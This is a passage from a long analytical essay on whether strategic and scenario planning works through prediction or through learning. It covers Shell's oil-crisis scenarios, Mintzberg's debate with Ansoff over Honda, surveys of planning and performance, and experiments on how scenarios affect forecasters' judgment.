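The planners got the direction right and explained the causes fairly well, but they were about two years out on the date, and their worst case for the price was a little over half the actual price. They had certainly improved since January 1971. Jefferson says he had told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12, but he was recalling a private conversation from half a century earlier, so his claim deserves less weight than the scenario books.

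Even the date of the most famous image, "the Rapids", is uncertain. Wack compared Shell in 1973 to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and used the name for that year's scenarios. Jefferson credits the term to a colleague, Gareth Price, and says it was new in a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo. People at Shell may have used the phrase in talks before anyone printed it. Still, Wack led the work and wrote his article twelve years later, so it is not the best guide to what managers heard before the embargo.

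It is also unclear whether Shell's managers learned from the scenarios or from the embargo. Wack wrote that if any managers remained unconvinced, "the events of October soon made them believers". By his account, the scenarios were useful after the shock, when managers from Finland to New Zealand already had a common way of talking about it. This benefit is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the effect of the embargo, which managers at every other oil company learned from too.

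Historians have been more critical of Wack than business writers have. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), Jenny Andersson writes of "hyperbole" in the management literature after his two articles and of a "mythologization" of scenarios by his disciple Peter Schwartz. She notes that the economic historians who wrote Shell's corporate history were on its payroll. She argues from the company's scenario archive at Oxford that the scenarios were also tools of influence. Shell showed early ones to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, and used later ones to present a future in which oil had no troublesome limits. A scenario that a company writes to persuade others may not teach the company much. The archive also contains almost nothing on the climatic effects of burning fossil fuels until the late 1980s, a large omission for an oil company's planners.

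Jefferson approves of scenarios in general, and calls Shell's ability to think in alternative futures "a huge advantage". He gives an example from 1975, when the company's chemicals planners saw demand picking up and were considering a big expansion. With help from the scenario work, he persuaded them that their customers were only restocking. His advice was useful because he had read the market correctly.

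He also describes a case in which planning changed what Shell did, with expensive results. The scenario book of January 1971 suggested that higher oil prices would make room for coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a gas-cooled reactor design. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out its share in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning who had started the scenario work, recalled that the investments in coal and nuclear power resulted directly from that work. The scenarios had changed how Shell's managers saw the world, but part of the new view was mistaken.

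The nuclear purchase is a serious problem for the strong claim that accuracy is irrelevant to a plan's worth. Shell's managers eventually learned that the reactor would not be profitable, but only through owning a half share in it, which fits the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's objection that organisations learn by acting.

### What remained two years later

If planning improves later judgment, the improvement should last for a while. To his credit, de Geus reported evidence that at Shell it often didn't last. *Strategy Reviews as Learning*, an essay on his website, describes a group of internal consultants whom Shell's operating companies could hire when they were stuck on a problem.

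The consultants first interviewed 15 to 25 people in private. They usually began by asking what three questions each person would put to the oracle at Delphi. They also asked what might keep the manager awake at night and what he would like on his tombstone. From hundreds of pages of notes, they listed the things that needed doing, the beliefs nobody in the company questioned, and the dilemmas that split the team. One common belief was that Shell was only good at big business, which ruled out anything that had to start small.

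The consultants then showed all this to the management team, with anonymous quotations. Tempers could take a couple of hours to cool. The team then arranged its ideas on magnetic hexagons on a whiteboard until it had a shared map of the problem, and ideally turned the map into a computer model. De Geus insisted that the managers play with the model themselves, because they couldn't learn what they needed just by designing it.

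In four years the consultants worked with about 40 companies and business units. Managers liked the reviews so much that their superiors worried the managers were handing over their responsibilities. The reviews led to many difficult decisions. But when Shell checked two to three years later, it found "not a trace" of the more disciplined methods the consultants had introduced.

The checks looked at procedures, and a manager can drop a procedure but keep a better understanding of his business. Teams also change, and some of the people who had learned from the reviews had presumably moved to other jobs. Either way, de Geus had hoped the reviews would make Shell better at handling later problems, but they seem to have helped only with the problem at hand. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) draw a similar lesson in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*. They write that Shell's later scenarios were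 perhaps less farsighted than the early ones but had much more effect, because senior leaders felt that they owned them. Even so, the method took root only after training, coordination and a redesign of the whole planning system.

In January 2004 Shell cut its published figure for proved reserves, the oil and gas it could be reasonably certain of producing, by about a fifth. The chairman resigned that March, and American and British regulators fined Shell about $150 million. O'Reilly's *Intent Is No Guarantee of Learning*, an extract from a textbook on knowledge management, points out the irony that Shell was consciously using the idea of the learning organisation at the time of the scandal.

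De Geus had retired years before the scandal, and no scenario can stop a company from misreporting its reserves. The scandal still bears on his argument because he thought a company that learned well would act quickly on signals, and this signal came from inside Shell. In November 2003 the head of exploration told the chairman in an email that he was sick and tired of lying about the reserves. By then people at Shell knew what was wrong, but it was hard to get the company to act, and exercises about the outside world would not necessarily have helped.

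### One company's survival

Shell is still one of the world's largest oil companies, but that is weak evidence for the way it planned, because it survived two world wars and the Depression before it began using scenarios. De Geus gave the company's age in 1990 as 100 years, and it had used scenarios for only about the last twenty.

There are other explanations for Shell's success. The economist John Kay, in *Shell* (2004), thought its greatest advantage was the quality of its managers, since it had recruited the best graduates before banks and consultancies could tempt them away. Good managers might plan well but also prosper for reasons unrelated to planning. Kay named Exxon Mobil and General Electric as two other companies that had stayed among the world's largest for a century. Exxon did so while relying much more than Shell on a single central forecast of energy demand. Arthur D. Little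 quotes General Electric's chief executive, Jack Welch, as someone who had come to share de Geus's belief in learning, but General Electric has since split into three companies.

The study of old companies has a similar weakness, because it looked only at survivors. According to *Companies*, another page on de Geus's website, the study began when Shell's planners reported on firms that had moved into new businesses. The chairman was unimpressed, because the firms were small and the moves too recent, and asked for examples older than Shell. The planners found that the older companies had noticed change early. But they couldn't tell whether this was why the companies had survived without also studying companies that had failed. Some of those may have noticed change just as early, but lacked the money to respond or guessed wrong about how to respond.

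Christian Stadler tried to improve on this by comparing each survivor with another company. In a summary for Warwick Business School, he describes choosing nine European companies, including Shell, that were at least a century old and had outperformed the stock market by a factor of at least 15 over 50 years. He matched each with a company of similar age, from the same country and industry where possible, that had done well but not as well. He told Rorotoko that Shell was matched with BP. This is better than studying survivors alone, but BP has also lasted more than a century, so the comparison can't show what keeps a company from failing. Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgment avoid this problem, because the researchers decide who gets the scenario before anyone knows who will do well. Stadler's list of exceptional companies also included Nokia, which within a few years lost most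 of its smartphone market and sold its phone business to Microsoft.

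## Mintzberg's objection that organisations learn by acting

Shell owned half of its reactor, and learned from that experience that the reactor would lose money. Henry Mintzberg, a professor of management at McGill University in Montreal, thinks organisations learn most of what they know about strategy in roughly this way, by trying something and seeing what happens, though usually at less expense. He agrees with de Geus that companies need to learn, and cites de Geus's article as a sign that the more progressive planners were beginning to accept this. But he doubts that much of the learning happens in planning exercises.

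Mintzberg (1994) writes in *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning* that people think in order to act, but "we also act in order to think". A company can therefore arrive at a strategy without planning it. In his example, a salesperson persuades an unusual kind of customer to try a product. Other salespeople try the same thing with their customers, and before long the company is selling in a market that nobody at head office chose. Mintzberg calls a pattern that forms out of separate actions in this way an emergent strategy, and one that senior managers intended from the start a deliberate strategy.

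Mintzberg's favourite recent example, from an interview with Puyt and Antoniou (2026) in *Perspectives in Strategy*, is about IKEA. A worker couldn't fit a table into his car, so he took the legs off. Then somebody realised that customers must have the same trouble, and the company began selling furniture in pieces. A planning meeting probably wouldn't have produced the idea, although somebody still had to work out that the worker's problem was one customers shared.

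Mintzberg's objection is a bigger problem for Eisenhower and de Geus than a few bad forecasts would be. Even if what people learn from planning is worth more than the predictions, both could be worth very little compared with what people learn by doing the job.

### Three fallacies of formal planning

In *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, Mintzberg uses "planning" more narrowly than Eisenhower did, to mean a formal procedure that breaks decision-making into steps and ends in a written set of decisions that fit together. He doesn't mind managers going up a mountain to talk about strategy, but he sees no need to call that planning. He repeats the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's joke that if planning is everything, maybe it's nothing. His objection to planning in this narrower sense has three parts.

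The first fallacy is **predetermination**. A company that commits to a fixed course of action has to control its surroundings, predict them, or assume they will stay the same. Mintzberg thinks companies can rarely do any of these for long. He cites the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, who thought that seasonal patterns are predictable but that sudden breaks, such as a new technology or a jump in prices, are practically impossible to forecast. Conditions also have to stay the same while the planners work. Mintzberg gives the example of a strategy that is due on 1 June and that the board approves on the 15th, and suggests that competitors won't wait for the approval.

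Mintzberg is especially scornful of Igor Ansoff, whose 1965 book *Corporate Strategy* did more than any other to make planning popular. Ansoff defined a firm's planning horizon as the period over which it can forecast to within about 20 per cent. Mintzberg asks how any firm could know how long that period is. A firm could keep its old forecasts and check how wrong they were after one, two and five years, which would give it a fair idea of its horizon in ordinary times. But it couldn't tell from those errors that ordinary times were about to end, which is the case Mintzberg cares about.

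The second fallacy is **detachment**, the belief that some people can make the plans while others carry them out. Mintzberg traces it to Frederick Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers and prescribed their movements. Senior managers who work this way depend on figures, which arrive late, omit whatever can't be counted, and combine things that should stay separate. Mintzberg says good managers rely a lot on gossip. They also have to look at things themselves from up close, because a forest seen from a helicopter looks like a green carpet.

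Mintzberg's most dramatic example is the battle of Passchendaele in 1917, where the British plan made no allowance for the rain and the attack caused about a quarter of a million casualties. He repeats a claim that no senior officer set foot on the battlefield in four months. That claim is doubtful, and some generals certainly knew about the mud, but staff officers can lose touch with the front without being that ignorant. Mintzberg also makes a further point that doesn't depend on this story. When a strategy fails, the people who devised it tend to blame the people who carried it out, but he argues that a strategy its own staff cannot carry out was a bad strategy.

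The third fallacy is **formalisation**, the belief that a procedure can produce a strategy. Planning is analysis, which breaks things into parts, but a new strategy requires synthesis, which combines things in a new way. Mintzberg's example of synthesis is Edwin Land, whose three-year-old daughter asked in 1943 why she couldn't see the photograph he had just taken of her. Within an hour Land, who already knew much about optics and chemistry, had conceived the Polaroid camera. Mintzberg complains that the diagrams in planning manuals don't explain how to have an idea like that. Planners also tend to work with the divisions and product lines the company already has, so they extend old strategies or copy other people's.

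Mintzberg therefore concludes that strategic planning should be called "strategic programming". Once somebody has a strategy, planners can spell it out, break it into jobs and fit it into budgets. He thinks even this is worth doing only where conditions are fairly stable and many operations must fit together, as in an airline's schedule. The loading lists for Normandy were programming of this kind, and it was better to plan them in advance than to let them emerge through action.

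The first fallacy hardly applies to planning as learning, since Eisenhower assumed that the forecast would fail and Shell's planners prepared for several futures. De Geus tried to avoid the second by having managers play with the computer models themselves, but some detachment remains. A manager using a model still relies on somebody else's summary of the world, and he can't learn anything from it about his customers that its makers didn't know or assume. Similarly, the wargamers at Newport couldn't learn from their games what the games' designers didn't know about Japanese torpedoes.

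### Two accounts of Honda

Mintzberg's main evidence that companies learn by acting is Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market in 1959. Five years later, according to Kay (2004) in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, Honda made half the motorcycles sold there. Its best seller was the Super Cub, a light 50cc machine, in a country where motorcycles had been large and noisy and their riders smelt of oil.

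The first account comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that the British government hired to find out why the British motorcycle industry was collapsing. Between 1968 and 1974 the British share of the American market for larger motorcycles fell from 11 per cent to 1 per cent, while Honda's reached 43 per cent. BCG's 1975 report attributed this to costs. Honda had first built small motorcycles in enormous numbers for Japan, which lowered the cost of each machine. It could then charge low prices, sell more and reduce its costs further. According to Mair's *Learning from Japan* (1999), the consultants had no figures for Honda's costs and had to infer them from its falling prices. Business schools turned the report into teaching cases in which Honda appeared to have a master plan.

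The second account is a 1984 article by Richard Pascale, an American management writer who went to Japan and interviewed the Honda executives involved in entering the American market. Kihachiro Kawashima, who had gone to explore that market, told him that they had no real strategy. The Japanese government limited how much money they could take abroad. The team brought four models in equal numbers and expected to sell the larger ones, which then developed mechanical problems. Meanwhile, shops that didn't normally sell motorcycles were asking for the Super Cub, so the team supplied it, and sales rose quickly. Even the slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" came in 1963, after sales had started to climb.

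Pascale's findings delighted Mintzberg, who wrote in 1987 that Honda's managers had made almost every possible mistake and that the only thing they did right was to learn at first hand. He told Puyt and Antoniou that Michael Porter of Harvard missed Pascale's presentation of the findings at a conference, and that people in the audience snickered the next morning when Porter praised the original Honda case.

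The two accounts mostly address different questions. BCG wanted to know why Honda could beat British firms on price, and devoted only two short passages to how Honda had got into America. Pascale wanted to know how a few managers in California decided what to sell. Honda's luck with the Super Cub would have been worth much less without a factory in Japan that could make hundreds of thousands of them cheaply, but the managers could not have learned from the factory which model Americans wanted.

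Mair also thinks that Honda planned more and learned less than Pascale's readers suppose. He relies largely on a history of the company by Tetsuo Sakiya. Takeo Fujisawa, who ran the business side of Honda, chose the United States against the advice of subordinates who preferred other markets, because he thought success there would spread elsewhere. He believed from the start that the Super Cub could sell in America. Honda had already sold small motorcycles through bicycle shops in Japan, so the team in California discovered that America was more like Japan than they had expected. A quarter of the machines they brought were Super Cubs. Some later writers have embellished the story by saying that the Super Cubs were there only for the staff to ride.

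The usual version also leaves out what happened later. In 1966 Honda's American sales fell from about 20,000 a month to 8,000, and at worst 2,000, leaving it with 300,000 unsold motorcycles and a risk of bankruptcy. Fujisawa blamed the company's complacency in not updating the Super Cub. Honda recovered in the late 1960s with larger motorcycles, the kind its managers had first expected to sell, so their forecast was fairly good for 1970 even though it had been wrong for 1960.

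### One success selects for luck

Suppose a hundred companies each enter a foreign market without much of a plan, and each has a one in twenty chance of great success. About five will succeed. Researchers will interview executives at those five about how they kept an open mind, but few people will interview executives at the other 95. Even if all five accounts are true, we can't tell from them whether a company should go abroad without a plan.

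De Geus's survey of very old companies had the same defect, so neither side can use that defect against the other. Mair examined seven influential treatments of Honda, from both camps, and found that none of them discussed its crises. He counts at least four between 1954 and the early 1990s. The last does not fit well with the view of Honda as a company that learns from the ground up. From the mid-1980s its American dealers, who were closest to the customers, kept asking for minivans and sport-utility vehicles, but Honda's engineers preferred sporty cars and the company held out for about ten years.

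Kawashima may also have misremembered. He was describing events from more than twenty years earlier, much as Wack was looking back when he wrote about Shell, and successful people may enjoy recalling how little they knew. His account deserves more weight than BCG's on what the team intended, since he was there and the consultants never asked, but less weight on why Honda won.

### Ansoff's reply

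In 1990 Mintzberg published a long attack in the *Strategic Management Journal* on what he called the design school, which holds that senior managers should consciously work out a strategy and then carry it out. Ansoff (1991) replied in the same journal with *Critique of Henry Mintzberg's ‘The design school’*, which argued that the attack was deficient in both its method and its facts. He thought Mintzberg's account of how companies make strategy didn't match what companies were doing by then. Puyt and Antoniou quote him describing himself as a card-carrying member for forty years of a school that Mintzberg had consigned to obscurity.

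Ansoff's more lasting point was that trial and error suits a firm whose surroundings change slowly enough for it to make a mistake, notice it and correct it. If they change faster, the firm will still be learning about conditions that no longer exist. Planning saves time because managers can rule out some bad options without trying them and can start to respond before the need is obvious. Trial and error is also expensive when mistakes take years to show or can't be undone. For example, an oil company that orders the wrong refinery may discover the mistake only after the refinery is built.

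Mintzberg replied in the same journal under the title "Learning 1, Planning 0". Using Honda as his example again, he argued that a rational planner would never have tried to sell small motorcycles to Americans. He accepted that planning has a place, but only after people have discovered informally what works. This is a good reply to someone who thinks analysis can produce a strategy unaided, but it doesn't answer Ansoff's point about cost, because Honda's experiment cost very little. The Super Cubs were already in the country, the shops were asking for them, and the team could have stopped if nobody had bought any.

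Michael Goold, who had helped write the BCG report, pressed the same objection. He asked what advice the British industry could have taken from the Honda story in 1975. He supposed it would have been to try some new models and build on whatever sold, but an industry close to bankruptcy couldn't afford that. Mintzberg answered that he was recommending that managers put themselves where the market could surprise them, not that they experiment at random. He added that the British industry had declined further after BCG's advice, though, as Mair notes, that doesn't show the advice was to blame. Goold admitted that BCG hadn't found a workable answer either.

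Both men held less extreme views than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*, Mintzberg quotes his own view from 1987 that strategy-making "walks on two feet, one deliberate, the other emergent", and that neither makes much sense alone. Puyt and Antoniou think nobody definitively settled the debate. The two men argued largely about one motorcycle company, which was unlikely to be enough to settle it.

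### What surveys of firms can show

Mintzberg also claimed that the many studies meant to prove that planning is beneficial had failed to do so. He was right that they had not proved it, but a 1991 review by Brian Boyd, which he cited, found a small positive relation between planning and financial results. Later researchers have found more evidence of such a relation.

Peter Brews and Michelle Hunt wrote *Learning to Plan and Planning to Learn* (1999) partly to resolve the dispute between Mintzberg and Ansoff. They surveyed 656 firms and found that good planning combined formal, specific plans with step-by-step adjustment, especially in unstable industries. Firms in those industries had better developed planning than firms in stable ones and were readier to change their plans. This counts against Mintzberg's claim that a flexible plan is a contradiction in terms. Planning was associated with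 better performance only in firms that had been planning for at least four years.

The four-year delay is consistent with planning working by training people, since skill takes time to develop. But the delay could also appear if firms that gain nothing from planning give it up within four years, because the firms still planning after that would look good even if planning had taught nobody anything.

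In *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (2019), Bert George, Richard Walker and Joost Monster pooled 87 correlations from 31 such studies, covering public bodies as well as companies, and found a moderate positive relation between planning and performance. A moderate correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which would leave around nine-tenths of the variation in performance to other causes. The relation was stronger when researchers had measured formal planning in particular, the opposite of what Mintzberg's third fallacy would suggest. It was also stronger when performance meant effectiveness, defined as how well an organisation achieved its goals. That may be partly because an organisation that writes its goals down carefully can choose goals it expects to reach.

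These findings make it hard to maintain that formal planning generally ruins organisations, but they are much less informative about why firms that plan do better. Planning may produce better forecasts, which the firms then act on, as the view of planning as prediction holds. Managers may learn something from planning, as de Geus believed. It may also be that well-run firms do most things well, including planning, and would have prospered without it. Profitable firms can also afford more planners. Each of these explanations would produce the same correlation, and more than one may be true.

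To separate the first two explanations, a researcher would need to know what each firm had forecast and whether it came true. If firms with badly wrong forecasts still did better than similar firms that had made no plans, learning would be the more likely explanation. To rule out good management as the cause, researchers would have to choose at random which firms plan, and few chief executives would agree to that.

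### When nobody can try the real thing

Mintzberg is right that organisations usually learn more from experience than from planning, where they can get it. Real customers can refuse to buy for reasons no planner has thought of. But learning by acting works only if results appear soon, people can tell what caused them, and the organisation survives its mistakes and can try again. Selling motorcycles from a shop in Los Angeles met all three conditions. Shell's half share in the reactor did not meet the first, because Shell took about eight years to learn from it.

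Some decisions leave little room for learning by acting. The Allies could not test different ways of invading France by carrying out several invasions. The closest they came was the raid on the port of Dieppe in August 1942, when about 6,000 troops, most of them Canadian, landed and withdrew the same day. More than 900 Canadians died. Commanders said afterwards that the raid had taught them things they needed in Normandy, such as not to attack a defended port head-on, but historians still argue about whether they needed a raid to learn that.

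Imagined experience is a substitute for real experience, and it is most useful in cases like this, where real experience would do too much harm or come too late. It works better when people can test at least some of it. Joseph Reeves could not have learned from the wargames at Newport how fast a real crew cleared the deck, but he could find out on the *Langley* without a war with Japan.

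## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgment

Most planners have nothing like the *Langley* on which to check their ideas. Researchers can still test whether scenarios teach people anything by giving them to one group but not another and comparing the two groups' judgments.

For a long time, few researchers ran experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for such experiments and found three, all with students.

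Researchers can measure whether working through a scenario changes people's opinions or their confidence in them, or whether it leads to better decisions or more accurate beliefs. Opinions and confidence are easiest to measure, because a researcher only has to ask the same question twice. But people can change their minds for the worse, and they can lose confidence they were right to have. De Geus and Wack wanted to change managers' minds because they thought the managers would then decide better. An experiment that records only the change of mind doesn't test whether people decide better.

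### Opinions that followed the scenario

Phadnis and colleagues wanted to study experts, so they ran one-day workshops at three American transport agencies: a state department of transportation, an ocean port and a federal agency. Each agency chose real investments to consider, such as highways and rail lines, and invited people whose knowledge it valued, including government planners and owners of freight companies.

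A few days before the workshops at the state department and the port, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment, looking thirty years ahead, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of several scenarios, keeping a similar mix of backgrounds in each group. The experts read their scenario, discussed it with their group, voted with poker chips for investments that would be useful in that future, and vetoed those that would be wasteful. They then answered the original questions again. After lunch, the groups presented their results to one another, and everyone answered the questions a third time.

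At the port, the experts had changed 288 of their 404 judgments by lunchtime. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47 per cent of all changes. When a group had found it wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 per cent overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 19 of 52 judgments.

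The scenarios changed the experts' minds, but it is doubtful that this was learning. Each expert had spent the morning on a randomly assigned future. Suppose two experts start with the same opinion of a rail line, and working on different scenarios makes one keener on it and the other less keen. At most one has moved towards the right answer. Both may have learned something true about their own scenario, for example that the line would be useful if more goods came through the port. But they were asked whether the agency should build the line, and their answers moved towards what would suit the future they had discussed.

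The agencies wanted everyone's advice, so there was no control group. People who answer the same question twice in a week often give slightly different answers, so some of the 288 judgments would probably have changed without any scenario. But random changes wouldn't have been in line with the scenarios.

### Wider ranges and greater confidence

People are often overconfident. When they give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer, the range contains it much less than 90 per cent of the time. Scenario planners have long claimed that imagining several futures is a remedy.

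Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found some support for the claim. He had MBA students choose strategic issues that interested them and forecast figures such as a profit margin or market share. The students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios. According to Phadnis and colleagues, he had no control group, so he couldn't tell whether the students would have widened their ranges just by thinking about the question for longer.

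In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked 186 psychology students to forecast the next fifty years on subjects such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Some students first read one scenario, some read two, and a control group read none. Students who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none, and those who had read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who had read one.

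The two results may not conflict. A range shows which values a person thinks are possible, while a confidence rating shows how much the person trusts their own forecast. Somebody who reads two stories about crime in Chicago may accept that almost any murder rate is possible but trust their forecast more because they feel better informed. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain the students were, but a second, conflicting scenario did not reduce their confidence.

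Neither result shows that anyone's judgment improved. A wider range is better only if the old one was too narrow. A student who predicts that next year's profit margin will be between minus 50 and plus 50 per cent will almost always be right, but the range is too wide to be useful to the company. Kuhn and Sniezek's students were forecasting as far as the 2040s, so nobody can yet say whether their extra confidence was justified.

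On average, the transport experts' confidence hardly changed. At the port it was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent at the end of it, although 198 of 285 judgments had changed. At the state department, the share of judgments that were "highly certain" was 46 per cent both before and after. Some experts had become surer and others less sure, and the changes cancelled out.

In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), participants who saw both a best-case and a worst-case scenario made more extreme forecasts, and were more confident in them, than those who saw only one. Participants forecast demand for products or the level of a stock market index on the assumption that one particular scenario came true, so seeing the opposite scenario should have made no difference. Planners who present both scenarios together in the hope of making managers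 more cautious may therefore have the opposite effect.

### Choosing flexible and robust options

A person shows *framing bias* if different wording changes their choice. For example, a manager may approve a project with an 80 per cent chance of success but reject the same project when a colleague says it has a 20 per cent chance of failure. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found in an experiment with 252 graduate management students that scenario planning reduced this bias, and that it improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did.

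The result on framing is more convincing than the one on decision quality, because the wording of a choice shouldn't affect the decision, whatever the future turns out to be. Decision quality was self-reported, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, and people who have just spent an hour on an elaborate method may well believe they decided well even if they didn't.

At the federal agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts how the agency should invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. The four options ranged from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside for that kind of infrastructure (the most flexible). The experts chose the least flexible option 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards. The share choosing the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

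That is roughly what de Geus would have hoped for, since a manager who has taken several futures seriously should be slower to commit fully to one. But the questionnaire told the experts how flexible each option was, and after a day of discussing different futures, participants might well have guessed which answer the organisers wanted and given it out of politeness. Keeping options open can also delay urgent work. American roads and bridges were in poor condition, and an agency that waited another five years might have done more harm than one that built a bridge slightly unsuited to later needs. The researchers suggest that this urgency may be why half the choices still went to specific projects.

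*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts more cleanly. Participants used a software tool to explore and recommend strategies for managing a fishery, with several objectives and a lot of uncertainty. One version of the tool presented scenarios and the other presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but people with the scenario version more often chose *robust* strategies, which performed well across the whole range of uncertainty, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

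A robust strategy is a good choice when nobody knows which future is coming, but if the future is known, it usually means catching fewer fish in exchange for protection the fishery won't need. So the experiment supports using scenarios in the conditions de Geus and Wack described, where forecasts fail just when they matter, but it doesn't show that scenarios are better than a reliable forecast.

### Phone sales

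In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) used invented data, which let them measure accuracy directly. They gave 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey graphs of demand for six phones and tablets over the past 20 weeks. The students forecast demand for week 21, estimated the chance of their forecast being within 5 per cent of the actual figure, and decided how many of each product to make. Demand varied at random around 125 units, with no trend, so the best forecast was always 125.

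One group of students saw only the graphs. The other two groups also read a hopeful and a gloomy short story about each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. In one pair of stories, a well-reviewed phone might sell better because of the economy, or the company might have a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

The students without stories missed the best forecast by an average of 16.9 units, compared with 24.3 for those with mild stories and 23.4 for those with strong stories. The students who read stories also made worse production plans, with expected sales of 628 and 643 units, while those who had only the graphs had expected sales of 665. The stories didn't make the students more cautious either. Of 408 answers about confidence, 402 implied that demand varied less than it did, and the groups didn't differ significantly.

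Goodwin and colleagues worked out a likely reason. People who extend a graph by eye tend to give too much weight to the last point, so if sales were high last week, they forecast high sales next week. The stories strengthened this habit by more than 40 per cent. The students seem to have believed whichever story matched the latest figure and ignored the other. Afterwards they rated the stories above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting. This is a good reason to distrust people's ratings of their own decisions, including the ratings given by Meissner and Wulf's students.

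The stories contained no useful information, because the sales figures came from a random number generator. Any attention to the supplier could only do harm. Wack's scenarios, by contrast, contained facts about oil reserves that Shell's managers needed. The experiment shows that readers don't automatically balance a hopeful story against a gloomy one, but it doesn't show that well-researched scenarios mislead people.

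Other results on accuracy are not much more encouraging. In 1987, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave people past sales figures along with optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios. According to Goodwin and colleagues, the scenarios made the forecasters more confident but no more accurate. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, calls the benefits of scenarios for forecasting performance "only circumstantial".

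### Why a detailed story seems likely

Two events can't be more probable together than either is alone. A break in diplomatic relations after an invasion is one way for a break to happen, so it can't be more likely than a break for any reason. People often judge the combination more likely, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction error*.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters would judge two events together more likely than one of them alone. They ran the test at a conference in 1982 and published the results the following year. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. Both groups gave very low probabilities, but the typical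 estimate for the two events together was about three times as high.

The invasion gives a reason for the break, so the longer story is easier to believe. But each added event makes the whole story less probable, unless the event was certain anyway. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 17 per cent chance. A reader who finds every step reasonable may still think the ending is likely.

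No forecaster had contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. The group with the short version may not have thought of Poland. If so, the detailed story was useful because it reminded people of a route to the break that they had overlooked. Schoemaker thought scenarios might work roughly this way, by using one set of biases to counteract another. A manager who gives no thought to cheap oil may need a vivid story that makes it seem more likely than it is. But nothing keeps the two errors the same size, and a good enough storyteller could leave the manager as wrong as before, in the opposite direction.

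Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues had people read a real patient's case history and explain why something might have happened to him later, such as suicide or a run for office. Explaining an event made people think it more likely, even when they knew the researchers had made it up. *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy*, a review of research on imagination, cites several experiments with the same pattern.

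The effect has exceptions. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine catching a disease. When the symptoms were hard to picture, those who tried to imagine them estimated a lower chance of catching it than people who hadn't tried.

A recent test on climate change also produced a result in the opposite direction. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) analysed answers from 1,654 people, some of whom read letters that an AI system had written in the voice of somebody living in the future. The letters presented one future in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Readers rated the better future as less likely than a control group did, by 0.42 points on the rating scale in one version and 0.30 in the other. Their estimates for the worse future didn't change significantly. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs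 repeating. Still, it suggests that describing an attractive future to make people believe in it may make them think it less likely.

### Tetlock's foxes

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Using a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he found that "foxes", who know many small things and distrust grand theories, made better forecasts than "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it to everything.

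Tetlock also tested the method that scenario consultants sell. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2006), he says they urge clients to imagine a wider range of futures and build a full story around the forces that could lead to each. One might expect this exercise to help hedgehogs most, by making them think more like foxes.

Jason Collins's review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* describes an exercise from around the time of Quebec's independence referendum, in which Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for this simple question added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the possibilities into many smaller ones, with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic trouble and bad feeling. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' added up to 2.09.

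Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a break-up. She is then shown four separate routes to it, finds each somewhat plausible, and gives each one 10 per cent. Her total is now 40 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about Quebec. Foxes inflate their estimates in this way more than hedgehogs do because they are good at seeing the merits of unfamiliar ideas. According to Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review *Expert Political Judgment*, the inflation was also greater for experts than for people outside their own field, and greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same.

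The usual remedy is to have people adjust their probabilities until they add up to 1. Hedgehogs who did this mostly went back to their original forecasts. Foxes kept some of the beliefs they had formed during the exercise, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte describes the evidence for this loss of accuracy as limited. The finding is still a serious problem for planning as learning, because the exercise made forecasts less accurate among the people whose minds it changed most.

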